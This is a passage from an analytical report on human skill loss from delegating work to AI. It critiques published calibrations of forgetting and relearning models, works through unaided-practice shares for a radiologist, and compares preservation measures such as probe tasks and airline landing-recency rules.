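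The fit also fixes the learning rate, λ, at 1 per period. If the periods are quarters, λ is 4 a year, well above the 1.4 suggested earlier as an upper limit for professional judgment. Letting λ vary raises Δ to about 3.7 and lowers the critical share to 6 percent. If λ is 0.3 a year, the same data imply a Δ of about 14 and a critical share below 2 percent.

Three changes are too few to choose between these answers. The modeller could decide between them by having some people work entirely unaided for several periods. The model has no forgetting term for these people, so the modeller can estimate λ separately from their results.

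Small samples also make her skill hard to estimate precisely. She does 40 of the 50 cases herself in the first period. If the losses on single cases have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of her estimated skill is about 0.026, which is larger than the drop from 0.70 to 0.68. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 280 probe tasks.

### Why the probe tasks have to be random

Huang and Vishnoi warn that we can't infer a person's skill from the cases she already does without AI if she chose them herself. Scoring such self-chosen cases therefore can't replace the probe tasks.

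Suppose half of a radiologist's scans are easy and half are hard. She reads the easy ones at 0.90 and the hard ones at 0.50, so her skill is 0.70. Over a year, she hands all the easy scans to the AI but forgets nothing. Her average on the remaining scans is now 0.50. A modeller who mistook that average for her skill would calculate a forgetting rate of 0.34, which is above the range suggested for experienced judgment.

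The error can also go the other way. Suppose she hands over the hard scans and really does lose a fifth of her skill on both kinds. She then scores 0.72 on the easy scans she kept, slightly above her old average across both kinds, so the hospital would conclude that she had improved.

Adjusting for difficulty helps only if the hospital can judge how hard a scan is before anyone reads it. Choosing the probe tasks at random avoids this problem, provided the radiologist can't skip the ones she dislikes. The modeller should also count probe tasks as practice. Someone who delegates all her ordinary cases but does one probe task herself for every nineteen has a delegation share of 0.95, not 1.

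### How far the AI would have to fall

Once the modeller has φ and λ, the switching line shows how bad the AI would have to become before a return pays. After five years of complete delegation, AI quality must fall below 1 by more than

(1 − e^(−5φ)) × r/(r + λ)

The first factor is the skill she has lost. The second is how much that loss counts against returning, which depends on how fast she relearns and how far ahead the decision-maker looks. The table gives the result for a worker with a discount rate of 0.10 and a manager with a rate of 0.33.

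| φ | λ | Skill after five years | Fall needed, worker (r = 0.10) | Fall needed, manager (r = 0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.4 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.41 |

The earlier estimates for experienced judgment range from 0.04 to 0.3 for φ and from 0.3 to 1.4 for λ. At one extreme, the worker takes her scans back as soon as AI quality drops below 0.99, so there is hardly any ratchet. At the other, her manager keeps the AI until its quality falls below 0.59. The row with λ = 0.1 is outside this range and would apply only to someone who relearned as slowly as the slowest trainees learn.

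Within these ranges, the required fall is most sensitive to the forgetting rate, φ. Raising φ from 0.04 to 0.3 makes the required fall 4.3 times as large. Lowering λ from 1.4 to 0.3 makes it 3.8 times as large for the worker and 2.7 times as large for the manager. The required fall is two to three times as large when the manager decides instead of the worker.

The order changes after a longer absence because people who forget quickly have little left to lose. After ten years, the range for φ changes the worker's answer by a factor of only 2.9, so the relearning rate affects it more than φ does.

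The best single estimate of φ, from the Greek teachers, is 0.044. If it holds for radiologists and λ is 0.3, the required fall is about 0.05 for the worker and 0.10 for her manager. A hospital that trusted that estimate would learn more by measuring relearning next. Relearning is harder to measure than forgetting because somebody has to go back to unaided work, whereas probe tasks can measure forgetting while people continue to delegate.

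With the same ranges, Δ is between about 0.03 and 1, below the value of 2 that Huang and Vishnoi usually use. With an AI of quality 0.9, the critical share is then between 10 and 80 percent. Experienced people can probably delegate more than the published illustrations suggest, but the estimates are too imprecise to show how much more.

### A threshold at 0.85

The sudden collapse that Park and colleagues report at an AI quality of about 0.85 is a useful case for learning how to judge a calibration, because they support their model with data from several fields. Written with S, d and A, their equations are

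dS/dt = λ(S + 0.01)(1 − S)(1 − d) − φSd

dd/dt = d(1 − d)[γ(A − S) + δd̄]

The first is the law in which learning requires skill. In the second, γ is how strongly people respond to the gap between the AI's quality and their own skill, δ is the strength of social pressure, and d̄ is the average share that other people delegate.

Park and colleagues base the threshold on simulations that run for 200 steps. Average skill ends above 0.80 when AI quality is below 0.80, but at 0.59 when AI quality is 0.85 and at 0.16 when it is 0.90. They place the threshold where final average skill drops most steeply as AI quality rises.

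Everyone in these simulations starts with a skill of about 0.80, so an AI of quality 0.85 is better than they are from the first day. In a separate calculation where people start at 0.95 and delegate only 2 percent of their work, their skill stays near 1 for every AI quality below 1. Random disturbances in the simulations may explain part of the difference, but the figure of 0.85 seems to depend heavily on people's starting skill.

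The sensitivity checks don't consistently reproduce the 0.85 threshold either. Park and colleagues varied five inputs one at a time, and for three of them the threshold never fell as low as 0.85. They attribute this to the different baseline values used in these checks. One of the inputs, the breadth of tasks that AI can do, appears in neither equation.

#### Four rates from four observations

To calibrate the model, Park and colleagues turned one observation from each of four fields into a forgetting rate.

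| Field | Observation | Loss they infer | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with GPT-4 | Exam scores 17% below those of other students | 17% in four sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Endoscopists | Detection rate down by 21% | 21% in 12 weeks | 1.0 per year |
| Drivers with GPS | Correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and spatial memory | 30% in three years | 0.12 per year |
| Airline pilots | 38% failed basic tasks | 38% in 20 years | 0.024 per year |

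Adjusting one rate can always make the model match one observation, and a straight line would match it equally well. Park and colleagues acknowledge this but see value in the same equations working in all four fields. That is weak support, since the equations would have matched almost any decline. The simulations that produce the threshold don't use these rates. They set λ to 0.05 and φ to 0.03 per step, and a step has no stated length.

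Each observation also has its own problem. The students did worse than a comparison group, perhaps because they had never learned the material rather than because they had forgotten it.

The endoscopy figure comes from the four Polish clinics, where patients and workload also changed when the AI arrived. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, classes the result as a "signal", a label for findings from a single study or from a design open to other explanations. In the Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors' performance declined slightly over about ten months, which the same formula converts to a φ of 0.05 a year, one-twentieth of the Polish rate. The less experienced doctors improved, so their rate would be negative. Even allowing for some recovery after the Norwegian doctors stopped using AI, these rates differ too much for a single observation to be enough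 to calibrate the model for endoscopy.

Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, retested 13 drivers after about three years. Spatial memory had declined more steeply in those who had used GPS more, with a correlation of −0.68. That figure doesn't show how much memory anyone lost, because it could be the same whether the heaviest users had lost 3 percent of their spatial memory or 60 percent.

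For the pilots, Park and colleagues treat a 38 percent failure rate as a 38 percent loss of skill, because nearly all the pilots would once have passed. But the failure rate depends on the pass mark. For example, if pilots once averaged 90 points with a standard deviation of 10, about 2 percent would have failed with a pass mark of 70. If their average then dropped to 73, 38 percent would fail, although the average score would have fallen by only 19 percent. In their simulator tests, Casner and colleagues counted an error whenever a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed. A limit of 20 knots could have produced fewer errors from the same flying.

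#### School scores and internet use

The largest test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. Park and colleagues had no data on how much mathematics students delegated, so they used internet adoption instead. People can be online without delegating any mathematics, and the internet could also lower scores by distracting students. Curriculum changes and the pandemic may also have affected scores.

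This test covers only the skill equation. The internet figures replace d, so the fit does not use the reliance equation, which the model needs to produce two basins. Even a perfect match would therefore not show whether there is a threshold.

With three adjustable numbers, the model accounts for 94.6 percent of the variation in 102 scores. But much of that variation is between countries, and a model with so few shared numbers presumably starts each country at its own first score. A forecast that every country repeats its first score might do nearly as well, so readers need that comparison to judge the fit.

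Park and colleagues also count a mismatch between their model and the school data as support. The average score fell by 5.6 percent, less than the model predicts for the breadth of tasks they assumed. They call this smaller decline "itself a validating prediction", because it suggests that tools like calculators are safe. But the scores can't be used to test the model if both a large and a small decline support it.

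#### A threshold that AI has already passed

Park and colleagues measure AI quality by dividing an AI's score by an expert's on four tests, which cover general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. In their table, GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.96 in 2025. They treat these figures as upper limits. A less favourable estimate of GPT-4's law result would lower its average to 0.83.

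None of the workplace studies has since found anything like the simulated collapse. That doesn't refute the model, because nobody knows how much time a step represents, or therefore when the collapse should have happened. A 200-step simulation beginning with GPT-4's release would end in early 2027 if each step is a week, but would last two centuries if each step is a year.

### A checklist for claims of irreversibility

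The following questions apply to any model of this kind.

1. Does the model claim a lower level of skill, a loss that people could repair but don't, or a loss that practice can't repair?
2. What happens in the model if everyone stops delegating? If skill returns within a few years, any lasting loss comes from people's choices. If it doesn't, which assumption prevents it, and what is the evidence for that assumption?
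3. Do the simulations use the rates that the modellers estimated, and do they run in years?
4. Are there more observations than adjustable numbers? Does the model predict new data better than a simple curve does?
5. Do the data measure delegation itself, and unaided skill on randomly chosen cases?
6. Does the result hold for other starting points and for the whole range of plausible rates?
7. Did the modellers measure AI quality on the cases that people would otherwise handle?
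8. Can people in the model learn from teachers, records or colleagues hired from elsewhere?
9. What result would count against the model, and by when?

Each kind of claim would be refuted by different evidence. Suppose a model implies that practice can't restore a skill. A hospital could test this by randomly assigning half of the radiologists who have delegated for years to work unaided, then tracking the skill of both halves with probe tasks. If the unaided radiologists regained their skill, the claim would be wrong for that hospital, even if those radiologists later chose to delegate again.

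Testing for a ratchet requires observing radiologists' choices. The hospital could introduce the AI to different radiologists at randomly chosen dates, wait until it got worse or more expensive, and record who stopped using it. With φ at 0.2, λ at 0.3 and r at 0.10, a radiologist who has delegated for five years should keep an AI whose quality has fallen to 0.90, while an expert who has just started delegating should drop it. If both dropped it equally readily, the ratchet would be absent or too small to matter.

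Huang and Vishnoi name three results that would count against their model in the two-basin case. The first is that a person's position relative to the boundary between the basins does not predict her later unaided skill. The second is that early reliance makes no difference among people who started with the same skill. The third is that a better AI does not lower the share that people can safely delegate.

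The first of these is a weak test over a short period, because someone who delegates heavily and is losing skill will probably lose more next year even if there is only one long-run outcome. The test becomes stronger if researchers assign early reliance at random and then let people choose for themselves for several years. If people who started out delegating a high share ended up with the same skill as those who started with a low share, there would be no sign of two basins.

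A gradual fall in average skill as AI improved would cast doubt on a sudden threshold. According to Park and colleagues, their model differs from ordinary decay in predicting both that skill drops abruptly and that it does not recover after AI is removed.

Caosun and Aral propose a test for a decision-maker who looks ahead. A firm could choose at random which managers to pay for short-term results and which to pay for results over several years. The managers with short-term bonuses should use more AI, and their staff should lose more skill, but only where the AI's benefits are close to the range that causes a steady-state loss. If bonuses made no difference in those jobs, managers' focus on the short term would be a poor explanation for the loss of skill.

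## Deciding how much unaided practice to keep

A hospital that has estimated φ and λ can work out how many scans its radiologist should still read without the AI. On each practice scan, the hospital gives up the difference between the AI's result and hers, but she keeps some skill. The value of that skill is the chance she will need it multiplied by the loss it would prevent.

### Working out a practice share

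Suppose the AI's quality is 1.10 and using it saves reading time worth 0.20, so its net quality (A) is 1.30. The radiologist learns at 0.3 a year and forgets at 0.04, which are within the earlier ranges for experienced judgment. The other figures are invented. Each year there is a 10 percent chance (p) of a serious failure in which the hospital has to rely on her. If she had no skill at that point, the extra harm from missed cancers and delays, compared with if she had full skill, would equal 2.5 years of full output (L).

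Let u be the share of scans she reads unaided, or 1 − d. Once her skill has settled at its long-run level S, practice gains the hospital this much each year:

pLS − u(A − S)

The best share of unaided practice is 19 percent, which keeps her skill at 0.64. Practice then reduces her output by 0.19 × 0.66, or 0.13 of a year's output, and her skill is worth 0.10 × 2.5 × 0.64, or 0.16. Any share between 10 and 30 percent gives nearly the same small gain.

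The answer falls to zero when even the first few practice scans aren't worth their cost. Someone with no skill gives up the AI's whole output on each of them, and a small share u raises her long-run skill by about uλ/φ. In this example, practice therefore pays only if

pL > Aφ/λ

The right-hand side is 0.173, so the hospital should keep no unaided scans if the yearly chance of need is below 6.9 percent.

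The hospital loses less if she practises by recording her own reading before she sees the AI's, and the hospital then uses the AI's reading. The patient loses nothing, and the hospital loses only the 0.20 of reading time. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that she learns as much this way as from working unaided.

| Yearly chance of need | Best share, fully unaided | Best share, first attempt only |
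|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 51% |
| 10% | 19% | 32% |
| 8% | 8% | 27% |
| 5% | 0 | 18% |
| 2% | 0 | 6% |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |

The answer also depends on the other inputs. If the AI saved no reading time, the hospital should have her read every scan when the chance of need is 10 percent, because an expert would give up only 0.10 a year. If she forgot at 0.1 a year instead of 0.04, the hospital should keep no fully unaided scans.

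These shares are for a hospital that counts every year equally. A hospital that discounts future years at a rate of 0.10 would keep no fully unaided scans if the chance of need were 10 percent. If it used first attempts instead, its best plan would be to let an expert's skill fall to 0.59, which takes about 13 years, and then hold it there by having her make first attempts on 16 percent of scans. The expert can delay practice because she forgets slowly, but this plan works only if teachers and cases are still available 13 years later.

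### What a reversible choice is worth

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) and Claude Henry (1974) studied decisions in which one choice is permanent and the other can be reversed, such as whether to build on wilderness. They showed that comparing average outcomes favours the permanent choice too much if the decision-maker will learn more later. The reversible choice should be given extra value, called its *option value*, even by someone who doesn't mind risk.

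Suppose the hospital must decide now whether to close its unaided reading programme, and that once it closes, nobody can rebuild the skill. In the next period, the AI's net quality has an 80 percent chance of staying at 1.30 and a 20 percent chance of falling to 0.50. Its average is 1.14, above an expert's 1.00, so a hospital that looks only at averages would close the programme.

If the hospital keeps the programme, it can wait and then use the AI if quality stays high or its experts if quality falls, for an average of 0.8 × 1.30 + 0.2 × 1.00, or 1.24. Keeping the programme is therefore worth 0.10, so the hospital should keep it if it costs less than that today.

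The premium depends on how permanent the loss is. If the hospital could retrain people quickly enough to get 0.90 after a fall in quality, the programme would be worth only 0.02. The programme would be worth nothing if the hospital had to make its second choice before learning whether quality had risen or fallen, because it would choose the AI anyway.

The practice-share calculation already includes the value of having a skilled radiologist when the AI fails, so a hospital that added a premium for such failures would count that value twice. The premium corrects calculations that use only the AI's average quality.

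### Comparing the instruments

Some institutions already try to preserve skill. Singh and colleagues list settings without AI, a minimum number of unaided cases before a person gets access to AI, and a requirement to commit to a judgment before consulting it. They also report that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI.

| Instrument | What it changes in the model | Evidence on later unaided skill |
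|---|---|---|
| Minimum share of unaided cases | Limits the delegation share (d) | Indirect, from doctors who did about half their cases without AI |
| First attempt before seeing the AI's answer | Lowers the cost of practice | No long-term test |
| Delayed access for novices | Raises skill (S) before delegation starts | Indirect, from short learning experiments |
| Slower adjustment of reliance | Lowers κ, the speed of response to results | Theory only |
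| Longer evaluation periods for managers | Lowers the discount rate (r) | Theory only |
| Regular probe tasks | Reveals S and adds a little practice | No long-term test |

Requiring people to do a small share of cases themselves preserves some skill but may not stop them from relying on the AI. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, if the AI's quality is 0.9 and people forget a third as fast as they learn, a 20 percent minimum would hold skill at 0.43 for someone who delegates as much as the rule allows. She would still be worse than the AI, so she would keep delegating that much. Only a minimum above 75 percent would make everyone overtake the AI and then choose to take work back.

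In the mammogram test described earlier, radiologists missed more cancers after seeing the AI's wrong answers, which is another reason to have people answer before seeing the AI's answer. Tomašev and colleagues propose that experts also write down their reasons or list what could go wrong. They warn that people asked to review too much may start approving everything by habit, so the AI system should ask for more effort mainly when a case is important or uncertain. They have not tested these proposals.

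**Delayed access.** Under the baseline law with λ = 0.3, a trainee needs 4.6 years of unaided work to raise her skill from 0.2 to 0.8. In the earlier example with an AI of quality 0.5, this raises the share she can safely delegate from 9 to 59 percent. A delay that ends at a set skill level would suit trainees better than one that ends after a set number of years, since some learn faster than others. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a system that gives juniors tasks just beyond their present ability and withdraws the AI's help as they improve. This would both limit delegation and raise λ.

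Changing habits more slowly helps people who are worse than the AI and harms those who are better, so advising everyone to do it would help trainees at the expense of some experts. Huang and Vishnoi suggest responding faster to evidence against the AI than to evidence for it, which enlarges the high-skill basin in their simulations.

They also consider charging people for each case they delegate. A charge equal to a squared error of 0.03 would make people treat an AI of quality 0.9 as if its quality were 0.8. If people forget a third as fast as they learn, this charge would raise the critical share from 25 to 43 percent. Under the penalty in their model, a school could get the same effect by detecting and penalising a third of AI-written work.

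Judging managers over more years changes what they want, but it helps only if someone also measures skill, because a longer record of output could still hide a loss of skill. Probe tasks measure it directly. They are also the only instrument in the table that would show whether the others were working, so a hospital should probably start with them.

### What airlines require

Airlines have long had rules for keeping up skills that automation makes less necessary. eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, part of the American federal regulations, requires airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings within the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly, though they may do so in an approved simulator.

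A pilot who falls short must make three more takeoffs and landings under a check pilot's supervision. These must include a takeoff with a simulated engine failure and an instrument approach to the lowest limits the airline is authorised to use. The check pilot can demand extra manoeuvres and must certify that the pilot is proficient, so a lapse leads to a test as well as more practice.

Because the rule only sets a number of landings, it prevents long gaps between them but doesn't stop a pilot from leaving the rest of every flight to the autopilot. It also doesn't require the pilot to work the controls alone, though eCFR's *Pilot qualifications* requires captains who carry passengers on commuter and charter flights to make their three takeoffs and landings as "the sole manipulator of the flight controls".

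Simulators make the airline rule easy to meet. According to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, relief pilots on international flights have always routinely used them to meet it, and many domestic pilots did so during the pandemic. A hospital could similarly use old scans with known outcomes for practice, which would take time but put no patient at risk.

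The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, recommends in its non-binding guidance *Flightpath Management* (2022) that airlines encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals manually from time to time. Captains should decide when, after considering the weather, traffic and the crew's experience. The guidance advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. A hospital that set a practice share of 19 percent from invented figures would also be using a quota without that evidence.

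Encouragement may not change what pilots do. The FAA had issued a similar alert in January 2013, but *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), a report by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, said that the FAA had not checked whether manual flying had increased. Of the nine airlines the auditors visited, two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, and only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. One airline restricted manual flying to "low-threat" environments, but its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them.

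Unaided skill is hard to test. A pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots switch on the autopilot as soon as they can during a graded test. The auditors also cite a 2010 study of 30 airline pilots who scored below the FAA's standards as a group, although 80 percent of them said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The FAA says that familiar, repetitive exercises may not measure a pilot's true skill, and recommends including unexpected scenarios too. Probe tasks could have the same problems, which is a further reason to choose them at random and make sure the AI is off.

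Aviation therefore shows that a large industry can require regular practice and retest people who miss it, but not how much practice is enough. Neither the audit nor the guidance compares pilots under different practice rules, and airlines' good safety record could be due more to reliable automation than to the three required landings.

### When to let a skill go

Letting a skill go is right when the skill is not worth the practice needed to keep it, counting all its uses, including checking the AI and improving the worker's prospects elsewhere. This is most likely when the AI rarely fails, when its failures do little harm, or when people could relearn the skill in time. Another fallback can also replace the skill. If a second, independent AI reduced the yearly chance of needing the radiologist from 10 to 5 percent, fully unaided practice would no longer be worthwhile in the example above,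 although first attempts still would be.

A group can also let most of its members lose a skill. Suppose a region has ten radiologists and one good reader could handle any emergency. Keeping one of them fully in practice would reduce output by 0.30 of a year's output, compared with about 1.3 if all ten practised on 19 percent of their scans. The region would need a second reader in case the first retired or fell ill, but keeping two in practice would still lose less than half as much output as having all ten practise. The two readers would also have to be good enough to teach others if the region later decided to restore the skill.

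Closing a programme of unaided practice is harder to defend when the loss of human judgment would be permanent and the AI's future is uncertain. Before closing one, an institution can make the loss easier to reverse by keeping old cases with their outcomes and checking that someone can still learn from them.

### Who should pay for practice

An employer will keep too little unaided practice if others get much of the benefit. Suppose half of the losses that the radiologist's skill prevents would otherwise fall on other hospitals and their patients. Her own hospital would then count a benefit of 0.125 per unit of skill, below the 0.173 at which fully unaided practice becomes worthwhile, and would keep none. The best share of unaided practice for everyone together would still be 19 percent.

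At that share, her hospital would lose 0.05 of a year's output each year, while the other hospitals together would gain 0.08. If they paid her hospital an amount between those two figures each year, all of them would be better off. But no single hospital has much reason to offer, since it would benefit from the others' payments anyway. A levy on all the hospitals or public funding would be more dependable. The payment should depend partly on probe-task results, because otherwise her hospital could collect it for practice that taught her little.

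If the benefit of unaided practice goes to the worker, she could pay for it by accepting lower wages while she learns, as in Becker's theory. Singh and colleagues point out that standard pay scales limit such individual bargains, and a junior with rent to pay may not be able to afford lower wages. A loan or training grant would then be better than leaving the cost with an employer who has little reason to bear it.
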